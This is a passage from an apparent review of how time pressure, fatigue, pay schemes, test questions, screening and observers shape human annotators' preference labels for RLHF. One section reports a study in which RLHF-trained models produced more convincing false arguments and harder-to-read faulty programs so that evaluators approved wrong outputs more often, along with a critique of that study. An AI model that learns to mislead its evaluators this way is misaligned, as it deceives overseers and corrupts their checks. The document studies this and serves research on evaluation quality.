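Maddalena and colleagues also tested how best to divide a fixed amount of working time. They compared ten schemes, from 25 judgments of 6 seconds each to 3 judgments of 50 seconds. Among American workers, these two extremes scored 0.54 and 0.48 respectively, and five judgments of 30 seconds scored highest, at 0.61. Many hasty judgments can therefore match a few slow ones when their errors cancel out. The researchers recommend 25 to 30 seconds, but the scores vary too erratically to support such a precise optimum (0.46 at 10 seconds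 but 0.55 at 13.7). They also do not describe assigning workers to the time limits at random. Quality was lowest on two technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light, and they suggest that time limits may suit general subjects better.

A laboratory experiment in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) controlled the time limits more carefully. Each of 48 participants judged 120 documents, 40 under each of three limits, and the design balanced the order of the limits across participants. Half of the documents were relevant.

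| Limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant documents accepted | Irrelevant documents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% |

Accuracy hardly changed as the time limit got shorter, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the share of irrelevant documents that participants judged relevant rose from 23% to 30%, a statistically significant increase (p < 0.001). Overall, participants judged about 49% of documents relevant under the shortest limit and 43% under the longest. This shift hardly affected accuracy because participants also correctly accepted slightly more of the relevant documents.

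If hurried annotators are also more likely to say yes when judging chatbot responses, those given a short time limit would approve more responses when asked questions such as "Is this answer accurate?". As with contrast effects, this should distort choices between two responses less.

Rahbariasl also replaced half of the documents with one-paragraph excerpts. People judged the excerpts faster (10.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.9 for full documents) and about as accurately. Search researchers can therefore save time by shortening the material, but this wouldn't work for developers collecting ratings of chatbot responses, because raters would no longer be judging the original responses.

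In the experiment reported in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time evaluated the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than people who were short of time (p < 0.001 for each). But enough time did not guarantee careful checking. Among people who had it, those who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34% on evaluating trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those without one.

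*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 people moved towards an AI's advice in a pathology task, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The average was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The increase is modest, but it suggests that a tight time limit could make annotators more likely to accept a pre-annotated label.

### Three minutes to check an answer

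The best-known study of AI evaluation under time limits, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), kept the time limits fixed and compared how well people could check a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's answer and argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

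| Task and source of reward in training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena choices | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

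After training, the models' answers were barely more correct, but evaluators approved them more often. The arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the faulty programs were harder to read. The evaluators kept trying. They used the full three minutes on passages from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds) than on programs from the original (540 seconds).

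Both versions had the same time limits, so the increase in errors came from the change in the outputs. The study cannot show how many errors a longer limit would have prevented, but it might have been many, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. Some of the training did not rely on hurried labels, since the first reward model learned from people who had no time limit and the reward for programs came from automatic tests.

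Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned the training itself in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passages, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model but gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. They also used a newer language model and different prompting, but when they kept those changes and cut the passages again, the trained model did little better than guessing. They did not rerun the other training set-ups or the tests with human evaluators.

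The original authors told them that the limited information was deliberate. A reward model without the passage is in much the same position as an annotator with no time to read it, so the set-up illustrates what can happen when nobody checks the facts, but it is an extreme case. The measured error rates still show that people with three minutes accept many false arguments, but the study is only weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to produce such arguments.

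### Practice, fatigue and carelessness

Annotators usually speed up as they work. They may have learned to find the important evidence sooner, or they may be settling for less of it, especially if they are paid a flat rate per item. In the diffusion model, practice raises v and carelessness lowers the threshold a. For the annotator who averaged 19 seconds and was right 88% of the time, raising v from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the average time to 15 seconds and raises accuracy to 95%. Lowering a from 5 to 4.3 also cuts the time to 15 seconds, but accuracy drops to 85%. A developer who records only working time can't distinguish the two cases.

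Speed is also a poor guide to quality when comparing annotators. The fastest of the seven story annotators took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took 418. Removing the fastest annotator changed the results about as much as removing some of the much slower ones. The fastest annotator also kept a steady pace throughout.

In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), people rated chatbot answers on several qualities and took less time to give high ratings than low ones. Low ratings required an explanation, which accounts for part of the difference, but the pattern also held among ratings that required none. A developer who discarded the fastest labels as careless would therefore remove high ratings more often than low ones.

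Very fast answers can be a warning sign. The judges in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) saw two pieces of writing, produced under different conditions, and picked the one that seemed more human. The fastest quarter of answers, given in under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between the two conditions, while slower judges leaned towards one of them. The slower judges may have noticed more because they took longer, or they may have been more attentive to begin with.

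The same judges showed no sign of fatigue. They picked writing from the control condition 45.9% of the time in the first third of a session, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% at the end. These rates were all close to the 50% expected from guessing, though, so even if half of the judges had been guessing by the end, the last figure would have risen only to about 48%.

Quality can improve at the start of a session. In the relevance experiment without time limits, individual American workers' agreement with the trained assessors rose from 0.26 on the first article to an average of 0.42 on the last four of eight. Each article appeared equally often in every position, so easier articles at the end cannot explain the rise. Annotators in the tweet experiments flagged later items less often, but their sessions were longer. The two patterns are compatible, since people may learn the task in the first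 few minutes and later tire or change their standards.

Changes over several weeks are harder to study because the annotators, the instructions and the items usually change as well. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) kept the same annotators and some of the same items. Twenty-five annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each labelled 30 texts in the first week and about 175 others over the next two weeks, then labelled the original 30 again in the fourth.

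| Measure | First round | Repeat round |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 6.56 minutes | 5.86 minutes |
| Certainty, on a five-level scale | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Consequences described per text, experts | 2.28 | 3.27 |
| Consequences described per text, non-experts | 2.45 | 2.51 |
| Reported workload | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The annotators became faster and more certain, but they did not write less, as they probably would have if they were merely rushing. Experts in psychology and communication described noticeably more consequences of giving in to the influence. Remembering the texts may have saved some time in the repeat round, but annotators also sped up on the new texts in between. They found the work more demanding at the end, even though they were faster.

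It is less clear whether the labels became more accurate, because the dialogues had no established correct answers. Annotators changed many of their own labels. When they had identified a given technique, they kept that label only 65% of the time on average. Agreement between experts rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41, while agreement between non-experts stayed at 0.29.

Markiewicz and colleagues also used labels from both rounds to teach language models the task. With 30 labelled examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 when the examples came from the repeat round and 0.521 when they came from the first, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the annotators' combined labels on other texts. The researchers interpret this as a sign of higher data quality in the repeat round. But the same people had labelled the test texts after the first round, so the models may just have matched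 habits the group had developed by then. The researchers also held a session after the first round to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. The study had no comparison group that labelled nothing between the rounds, so the researchers cannot separate the effects of practice from those of the session.

When annotators speed up, a developer can tell whether the cause is practice or carelessness by including items with known answers throughout the project. Steady or rising accuracy at the faster pace suggests practice. Questions of taste have no correct answer, so a developer can repeat items instead, but this is a weaker check because a thoughtful change of mind looks the same as a slip.

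### Strain and the rater-state hypothesis

Fatigue might change which responses annotators prefer, as well as make their labels noisier. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress come to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. The reward model would then learn these preferences as if they were considered judgments of what makes a good answer.

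Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways that distressing material could affect how annotators compare chatbot responses. Annotators might still be under strain from labeling violent or abusive material on another project, or the comparisons themselves might involve users in crisis. Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing prompts could shift in the same direction, and averaging their labels would not remove the shift. In their illustration, 20% of labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points, so that response's overall share rises by 3 points. Nobody has measured the real figures.

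Their evidence that such strain exists comes from press reports and research on data work, which describe repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, insecure contracts, limited psychological support and pressure to keep working while distressed. Most of this evidence concerns content moderation and safety labelling, and much less of it concerns people who compare chatbot responses. These sources document working conditions but not their effects on labels. A high daily volume does not show how many minutes an annotator had for each comparison. Linking the conditions to the labels would require records of both for the same people.

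Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions:

| Prediction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The longer annotators' exposure to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Individual annotators' labels and work histories, which companies hold |
| Models show the validating style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions | Responses from each model to both kinds of prompt |
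| Models whose annotators worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma | Models with documented differences in annotators and conditions |
| On prompts about distress, models trained by strained annotators validate far more than they redirect | The same |
| When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, these models lean towards support | The same |

None of these has yet been tested. The researchers have planned a pilot study that would collect five responses to each of 200 prompts from three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3, to check whether their measures of the validating style are reliable. The pilot could hardly show whether strain causes the style, because the AI model GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the new comparisons used in Tulu's training.

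Even if the last four predictions came true, something other than annotators' strain could explain them. A company could produce much the same pattern by deliberately training its model to comfort distressed users and answer factual questions plainly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with a simple alternative, that training makes a model equally warm on every subject, but evidence against that alternative would also fit a deliberate policy. They accept that attributing the style to annotators' strain requires direct evidence from annotators.

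The first prediction comes closest to providing it, but annotators with long exposure may also differ in experience, employer and the prompts they see. Randomly assigning people to a stressful or a neutral task before they compare responses would avoid this problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a similar study and note that it would need ethical review, because the stressful task could harm people who have experienced trauma. Less harmful versions could vary only shift length or break timing, but they would test fatigue rather than distress.

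## Pay and quality checks

A developer or data vendor can change annotators' incentives by paying more, paying for time instead of finished items, offering a bonus for good work, or threatening to reject poor work and drop the people who produce it. People often conflate these when they discuss pay, although each encourages different behavior.

The unit of payment mainly affects speed. An annotator who earns £1 per comparison and spends six minutes on each makes £10 an hour, and can make £20 by spending three minutes instead. An hourly wage removes this incentive to rush but doesn't reward care. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, compared volunteers with people working under three payment schemes, none of which depended on quality. The scheme affected how fast people worked and how engaged they were.

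### Higher pay and the risk of rejection

In the best-known experiment on the level of pay, published in 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had participants put jumbled traffic camera pictures in order. Those paid more sorted more pictures, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate may not have felt generous. In a 2021 study of 359 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Auer and colleagues similarly found that neither starting pay nor raises had much effect on performance, although pay did affect who dropped out.

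Higher pay did improve the work in the experiments reported in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015). In the first, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers each proofread an article into which the researchers had inserted 20 typing errors. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents before learning any other terms, and the researchers then randomly split the workers into three groups. They told the first group nothing about a bonus, promised the second an extra dollar regardless of performance, and offered the third the dollar for finding 75% of the errors that other workers found. The researchers also guaranteed half of the workers in each group that they would be paid if they found at least one error.

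Among workers without the guarantee, the unconditional dollar and the conditional dollar each raised the number of errors found by about 1.3 (p = 0.036 and p = 0.042). Total pay averaged $1.50 per worker with the unconditional dollar but only 97 cents with the conditional dollar, because many workers missed the target. The guarantee lowered the number of errors found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus (p = 0.015) and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional dollar (p = 0.024).

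The effect of the guarantee suggests that workers normally treat their basic pay as conditional. On Mechanical Turk, a client can refuse to pay for work it considers poor. In *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, Vaughan (2016) notes that a rejection can also reduce a worker's future income, because many clients accept only workers with a high approval rate. She advises clients to reject work only in extreme cases.

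Ho and colleagues, including Vaughan, describe a worker's decision with this formula:

U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here q is the quality of the work, p is the basic fee, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of how likely they are to receive each payment. The worker chooses the q that maximizes U.

Suppose a worker believes that careful work raises the chance of acceptance from 90% to 98%, and would want 20 cents for the extra effort. With a fee of 50 cents, careful work earns only 4 cents more on average, so the worker hurries. Raising the fee to $1.50 increases the gain to 12 cents, which is still too little for this worker but would persuade people who mind the effort less. If the fee stays at 50 cents but there is also a $1 bonus, and care raises the chance of getting it from 30% to 60%, the gain is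 34 cents and the worker takes care. If the worker doubts that anyone will check the work before awarding the bonus, the gain falls back to 4 cents, and if acceptance is also guaranteed, it falls to zero.

Ho and colleagues suggest that in earlier experiments the tasks were easy enough for people to do well on low pay, or the instructions had already shown workers what would be accepted. In either case, higher pay would give workers little extra reason to try harder, which helps to reconcile the studies.

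### When bonuses improve the work

A bonus has to be large enough for workers to notice. In a further proofreading experiment, a 5-cent bonus on top of the 50-cent fee did not help, but larger bonuses did. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared many financial and social incentives on Mechanical Turk. Ho and colleagues note that its performance bonuses were only 3 cents on a 30-cent fee, which may be why most had little effect.

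The wording of the target also matters. When Ho and colleagues offered a dollar for finding 25% of the errors that others found, workers found 1.9 more errors than those who had to find five (p < 0.001), although 25% of the 20 errors is also five. Workers told to find five did slightly worse than workers offered no bonus. The reason is unclear, since they did not stop reading earlier, but workers with the percentage target did not know how many errors there were and may have aimed higher to be safe.

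Even a generous bonus cannot improve answers if extra effort doesn't lead to better ones. Ho and colleagues offered a $1 bonus on four tasks and checked whether workers without a bonus did better when they took longer.

| Task | Link between time and quality, without a bonus | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typing errors | 0.42 more errors found per extra minute | About 1.3 more errors found |
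| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | More correct answers (p < 0.005) |
| Copying out handwriting | None detected | No significant difference |
| Writing down heavily accented speech | None detected | No significant difference |

Workers without a bonus already copied 95% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for a bonus to improve accuracy. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but extra effort apparently did not help them understand the accents. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study covered just four tasks and used time as a proxy for effort.

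Preference labelling probably includes both kinds of task. An annotator who spends ten more minutes on a medical answer may find an error in it, but ten more minutes comparing two friendly replies to "Hello" would achieve little. Extra pay also won't help an annotator who can't read code to judge a program. A similar lack of knowledge could explain why the bonus showed no effect in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, since spotting many of the errors required knowing the labelling rules.

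### Paying annotators to agree

When annotators choose between two acceptable answers, there is no correct choice, so a vendor that wants to tie pay to quality usually has to compare each annotator's label with somebody else's. This gives annotators a reason to predict other people's choices.

Suppose an annotator prefers response A but expects 65% of other annotators to choose B, perhaps because B is longer. The vendor pays a 50p bonus if the annotator's choice matches that of a randomly selected colleague. Choosing A earns 17.5p on average, and choosing B earns 32.5p. If the bonus instead depends on matching the majority of five colleagues, the averages become about 12p for A and 38p for B, because a majority is easier to predict than one person.

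If the annotator's expectation is right and half of the people who prefer A switch to B, B's share of the labels rises from 65% to 82.5%, and its score advantage in the Bradley–Terry model rises from 0.62 to 1.55. The chance that two annotators agree rises from about 55% to 71%, so a developer who measures quality by agreement would conclude that the bonus had worked.

Shaw and colleagues found that rewarding agreement can make labels more accurate. Their workers did best when pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers. Ho and colleagues report that only one of the study's four performance-based schemes had a statistically significant effect, and it penalised workers whose answers differed from other people's. But the study could measure accuracy because its questions had correct answers. On such questions, a worker who expects others to find the right answer does best to look for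 it too. On a matter of taste, a worker's honest answer can differ from their prediction of what others will choose, and annotators who try to predict may rely on whatever is easiest to see, such as length or formatting.

The threat of removal can have the same effect as an agreement bonus, with more money at stake. An annotator who might lose weeks of work for disagreeing too often with a reviewer has a strong reason to learn the reviewer's taste.

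### Test questions

Vendors can mix in test questions with known answers, often called golden questions, to avoid comparing annotators on matters of taste. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good test question for preference data needs a clear answer and should look like the other items. If the answer is unclear, a wrong response may only reflect an unusual opinion, and if the question stands out, annotators may recognise it and take care only on the test questions.

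They find such questions by using an existing reward model to pick the pairs on which its prediction is most certain. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. They suggest having experts check the selection. They also suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions, because annotators could learn to recognise a small set. Workers also exchange information with each other. Vaughan describes a survey of 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers in which about 13% were in contact with at least one other worker, mainly through online forums.

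Liu, Cai and colleagues tested the method with 90 people on Prolific. Each judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were test questions. For half of the participants, the test questions were pairs on which the reward model was almost certain. The others saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the basic fee by answering both test questions correctly.

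| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that ordinary pairs are better at identifying good annotators, since the gap is 11 points instead of 7. This 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is at least about 5 points if passes and failures were evenly split. One of the added instructions also conflicted with the task, which was to pick the safer response. It told people to select the response that explained how to humiliate a former partner online. Someone who compared the answers carefully but overlooked the added line would have failed.

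The experiment does not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because nobody worked without one. The measure of accuracy also depended on earlier labels. The researchers chose the seven other pairs from those where a reward model strongly agreed with the dataset's existing preference, and they counted that preference as correct.

This could carry the effect of an old annotation setting into a new project. If the first annotators favoured long answers because of their screen layout, a reward model trained on their labels may be most confident about pairs where one answer is much longer. New annotators would then pass the test more easily by favouring length. Having people check that the preferred answer is better for a reason other than length would reduce this risk.

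### Incentive models for preference annotators

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study what a company can learn about its annotators when there are no known answers. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and picks at random on the rest. The annotator decides how careful to be, and the company can't observe η directly. It can have an expert label some of the same pairs, or show the annotator some pairs twice. Under either check, the chance that the two labels match is:

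P(match) = (1 + cη) / 2

The number c measures how well the check distinguishes careful annotators from careless ones. When c is 0, both groups match equally often. For an expert's check of one pair, c is 4 × (p − 0.5) × (e − 0.5), where p is the chance that a careful annotator would choose the first response and e is the chance that the expert would. If both are 95%, c is 0.81, and a fully careful annotator matches the expert 90.5% of the time. If both are 60%, c is 0.04 and the match rate is 52%, barely more than the 50% for someone who flips a coin.

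Expert checks are expensive when the two responses in a pair are close in quality. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that for three of four preference datasets, even an ideal inspector would need to examine 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to judge with reasonable reliability whether that person was careless. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is between a tenth and half of the week's work.

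Repeated pairs avoid differences of taste between the annotator and the expert. For these pairs, c is 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different label the second time. The researchers set δ at 0.02 in their main economic calculation, so a careful annotator repeats 99% of choices. That looks optimistic for close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 74% of strong preferences and 59% of slight ones, which would make c about 0.48 and 0.18 if they were fully careful. On this rough comparison, a company would need to repeat many more pairs than the calculation implies.

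A more serious weakness is the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer response, without reading either one, will give the same answer every time and pass a consistency check. A bonus for consistency would give annotators more reason to use such rules.

The company also has to decide how its checks affect pay. It can offer an all-or-nothing bonus, which the annotator receives if enough labels match, or proportional pay, which rises a little with every matching label. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful the annotator is. They assume that annotators dislike uncertain pay, so the company must pay extra to compensate for the risk that a careful annotator fails the check by bad luck.

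As the number of checked labels n grows, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n with proportional pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) with an all-or-nothing bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 25% of its earlier size with proportional pay and 44% with the bonus. The bonus performs worse because more accurate checks let annotators aim just above the pass mark, where they can still lose the bonus through bad luck.

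These results are theorems about annotators who understand the payment rule and weigh money against effort as the model assumes. The researchers illustrated them with existing preference datasets, using trained models in place of people's true preferences and invented values for how burdensome the effort is. They did not pay real annotators under either scheme, so it is unknown whether proportional pay would improve labels in practice.

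### Screening annotators

A developer can also test people before hiring them. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI screened prospective contractors by comparing their rankings of model responses and their flags for sensitive text with labels made by its own researchers. It looked for agreement of around 75%, and also assessed how well the contractors wrote answers to sensitive prompts.

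There is a strong case for a test like this. Online work attracts people who click at random to collect the fee, and Liu, Wang and colleagues cite error rates above 20% in many preference datasets, although some of those errors may be honest disagreement. If applicants must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 pairs, someone who flips a coin has only a 2% chance of passing. The test is less useful against workers who give the questions to a chatbot, since a good chatbot would probably match the researchers on most clear pairs.

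The same test can exclude careful people whose taste differs from the researchers'. Suppose all applicants read the responses carefully, but half share the researchers' preference for cautious answers and agree with the researchers on 85% of pairs, while the other half prefer direct answers and agree on 70%. About 93% of the first group would pass, compared with 42% of the second, so people who prefer direct answers would make up only 31% of those hired. The reward model would then learn a stronger preference for caution than the applicants had as a whole.

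OpenAI had people from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test evaluate the finished model, InstructGPT. They preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did, so the screening evidently did not produce a model that only the screened group liked. But InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at following instructions, and the comparison could easily miss differences in taste that would appear when outputs are closer in quality.

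Whether the narrowing is a fault depends on why the developer wants human judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' views to new cases, those who supply evidence about some fact, and those who have authority to decide because they represent the public. Comparing labels with the designers' own answers suits annotators who apply the designers' views. If annotators are meant to represent the public, their disagreement with the designers is part of what the developer wants to measure. Coyne considers agreement between annotators an unsuitable check in that case too.

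A developer can limit the problem by screening only on pairs where one response is plainly wrong or fails to address the prompt. In the example, if both groups matched the researchers on 95% of such pairs, nearly everyone in both would pass, and someone guessing at random would still have a 2% chance of passing. Passing would show that an annotator reads the responses and can recognise an obvious failure. A separate test of knowledge would be needed to show that they can judge difficult subjects.

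## Interviewers, observers and knowing the purpose

People adjust their answers to an audience even when no money is at stake. Survey researchers have studied this mostly in interviews, where another person hears every answer. Annotators seldom have an interviewer, but many know that a team lead may look at their labels or that the labels will train an AI.

### Answering in front of someone

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. In surveys, people overstate how often they vote and understate how much they drink. An interviewer encourages this because respondents' answers affect what the interviewer thinks of them. Admitting to a stranger that one didn't vote is more embarrassing than ticking "no" on an anonymous form.

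*The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007) examines surveys on racial attitudes. It hypothesizes that social desirability bias occurs only when respondents want approval, someone else can see their answers, and they have a clear idea of which answer would win approval.

Preference labelling can easily meet the first two conditions, since annotators want to keep their jobs and the software may store each label with the annotator's name. The third depends on the item. Few annotators could guess which of two soup recipes a team lead would prefer, but most could guess whether the lead would approve of choosing a crude joke over a polite refusal. If the hypothesis carries over to labelling, an observer's presence should change labels on the joke but not on the soup. The effect may still be weaker than in surveys, because annotators are judging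 a text rather than describing themselves.

Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau measured how an interviewer affects people's answers in a 2008 experiment, *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*. They randomly assigned recent university graduates to answer questions from a telephone interviewer, from an automated telephone voice or on a website. Some questions were about embarrassing facts, such as poor grades, and others were about flattering ones, such as donations to the university. The researchers then compared the answers with the university's records.

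The graduates reported more sensitive information, and reported it more accurately, on the website than to the interviewer. Results for the automated voice fell in between, although it had no live person listening, just like the website. The graduates' own histories also affected which questions they found sensitive, since a question about failed courses is awkward mainly for people who have failed one.

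Different people may agree to take part by telephone and on the web, so a gap between the two sets of answers could reflect who responded. The records made it possible to rule out this explanation, because comparing each person's answer with the record shows whether that person misreported.

Attitudes can't be checked against such a record. If people express more prejudice to a computer than to an interviewer, they may be answering more honestly, or they may be answering more carelessly. The same problem would arise if annotators chose blunter responses when nobody was watching.

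Merely believing that a person is involved can change how people behave. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. *It's only a computer (2014)*, a study of clinical interviews, used an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who thought software controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who thought a person did.

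Privacy can also make dishonesty easier. In an experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, people were more likely to cheat when they reported coin-toss results to a machine than to a person. Annotators are in a similar position when they report their hours or confirm that they read both responses to the end. Removing the observer could therefore make their opinions more candid but their reports about effort less reliable.

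### Interviewer effects and the design effect

An interviewer's race can affect answers as much as the presence of an interviewer does. In 1968, a year after major racial unrest in Detroit, Howard Schuman and Jean Converse randomly assigned Black and white interviewers to Black residents. One question was whether the respondent could trust most white people, some or none. 35% answered "most" to a white interviewer, compared with 7% to a Black interviewer.

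The interviewer's race strongly affected answers to questions about hostility to white people and militant protest, but had little effect on answers to most questions about living conditions or personal background. That fits the hypothesis about clear expectations, since respondents could easily guess which answer on trust might offend a white interviewer. The experiment doesn't show which group of interviewers heard the truth, because some respondents may have exaggerated their trust to white interviewers and others may have understated it to Black interviewers.

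Interviewers also differ in tone, pace and how they respond to a puzzled silence, so answers collected by the same interviewer tend to resemble one another. Survey researchers call the resulting spread between interviewers' results interviewer variance. They measure it with ρ, the correlation between two answers that the same interviewer collected from different people.

Suppose each interviewer collects m answers, each with variance σ². If the answers were independent, their average would have a variance of σ²/m. With a correlation of ρ between every pair, it is:

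variance of the average = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. If ρ is 0.02 and each interviewer collects 50 answers, it equals 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A survey with 60 such interviewers and 3,000 answers is only as informative as one with about 1,515 independent answers. On a yes-or-no question that splits evenly overall, even a ρ as small as 0.02 means that interviewers' underlying rates of "yes" have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

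To estimate ρ, researchers have to assign respondents to interviewers at random. Otherwise, an interviewer who works in a wealthy district will get different answers because of the district. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced this method in Indian surveys in the 1940s.

Most annotators read the questions themselves, but other people still influence their answers. A team lead explains what "helpful" means and settles doubtful cases. A reviewer sends some labels back, which shows annotators what the reviewer likes. The vendor's written guidelines give all annotators some of the same information.

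Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang studied this hierarchy in 2020 at two image-labeling companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. They concluded that the priorities of managers and clients strongly influenced how annotators classified the images, and that annotators largely took this for granted. The study relied on interviews and observation, so it did not measure the size of the influence. It also examined image labels, which differ from preference labels.

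The design effect could be much larger in annotation than in a survey because each lead oversees so many labels. Suppose a developer buys 3,000 labels from six teams, which supply 500 each, and ρ is again 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98, so the effective number of independent labels is about 273. Adding teams would raise that number much more than buying extra labels from the same six, which could never bring it above 6 / 0.02 = 300.

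There seems to be no published estimate of ρ for team leads in preference labelling, so the 0.02 is only an illustration. Each average also has its own design effect. Leads might differ greatly over how cautious a response should be but hardly at all over grammar, which would make the design effect large for caution and close to 1 for grammar. Developers could estimate both design effects if they recorded which lead was responsible for each label and assigned prompts to teams at random.

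The formula covers only differences between leads. If all six favour cautious answers equally, ρ is zero, but every team's labels still lean towards caution. Shared guidelines can have the same effect.

### Politeness to computers

A chatbot that asks whether its answer was helpful is asking for a rating of its own work. People tend to soften their criticism when another person does this, and *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether they do the same for a computer.

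Thirty people worked through a task on a text-based computer and then rated its performance. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical computer elsewhere, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more positive ratings, and their ratings varied less from person to person. A second experiment, also with 30 people, produced the same pattern with computers that spoke. The participants were experienced computer users, and they denied being polite.

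Each group had only about ten people, and the computers were from the 1990s. Heyselaar repeated the original procedure and reported in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) that people no longer treated a desktop computer this way. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) Heyselaar suggests that novelty explained the earlier result. Even frequent users in the early 1990s mostly used computers for email and word processing, so any social exchange with one was unusual.

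That explanation doesn't settle how people treat chatbots, which are newer and hold conversations. In a 2009 experiment, Laura Hoffmann and colleagues had 63 people talk for ten minutes to Max, an animated character that predates modern language models by more than a decade. People rated Max more favourably when Max asked the questions than when they filled in a paper questionnaire in front of it.

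*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, found that a chatbot's conversational, human-like writing style still increased people's sense of dealing with a social being, but its effects were generally smaller than in the original. The near-replication did not compare ratings given to the chatbot with ratings given elsewhere, so it provides no direct evidence about politeness.

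Designers of survey software have had a similar concern. Tourangeau (2001) discussed research suggesting that a voice or other humanlike feature in an interface could bring back the social desirability effects that computers were supposed to remove. In tests published in 2003, Tourangeau, Mick Couper and Darby Steiger found that such features had little effect on reports of embarrassing behaviour in web and automated telephone surveys.

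If politeness does affect ratings of chatbots, it should matter most for scores and thumbs-up buttons, because a user choosing between two answers from the same chatbot has no polite reason to favour either. Politeness in scores would distort the reward model only if it raised the scores of bad answers more than those of good ones. This is plausible because users have more criticism of bad answers to hold back. The reward model would then underestimate how much better users think the good answers are.

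### Training an AI in a bargaining game

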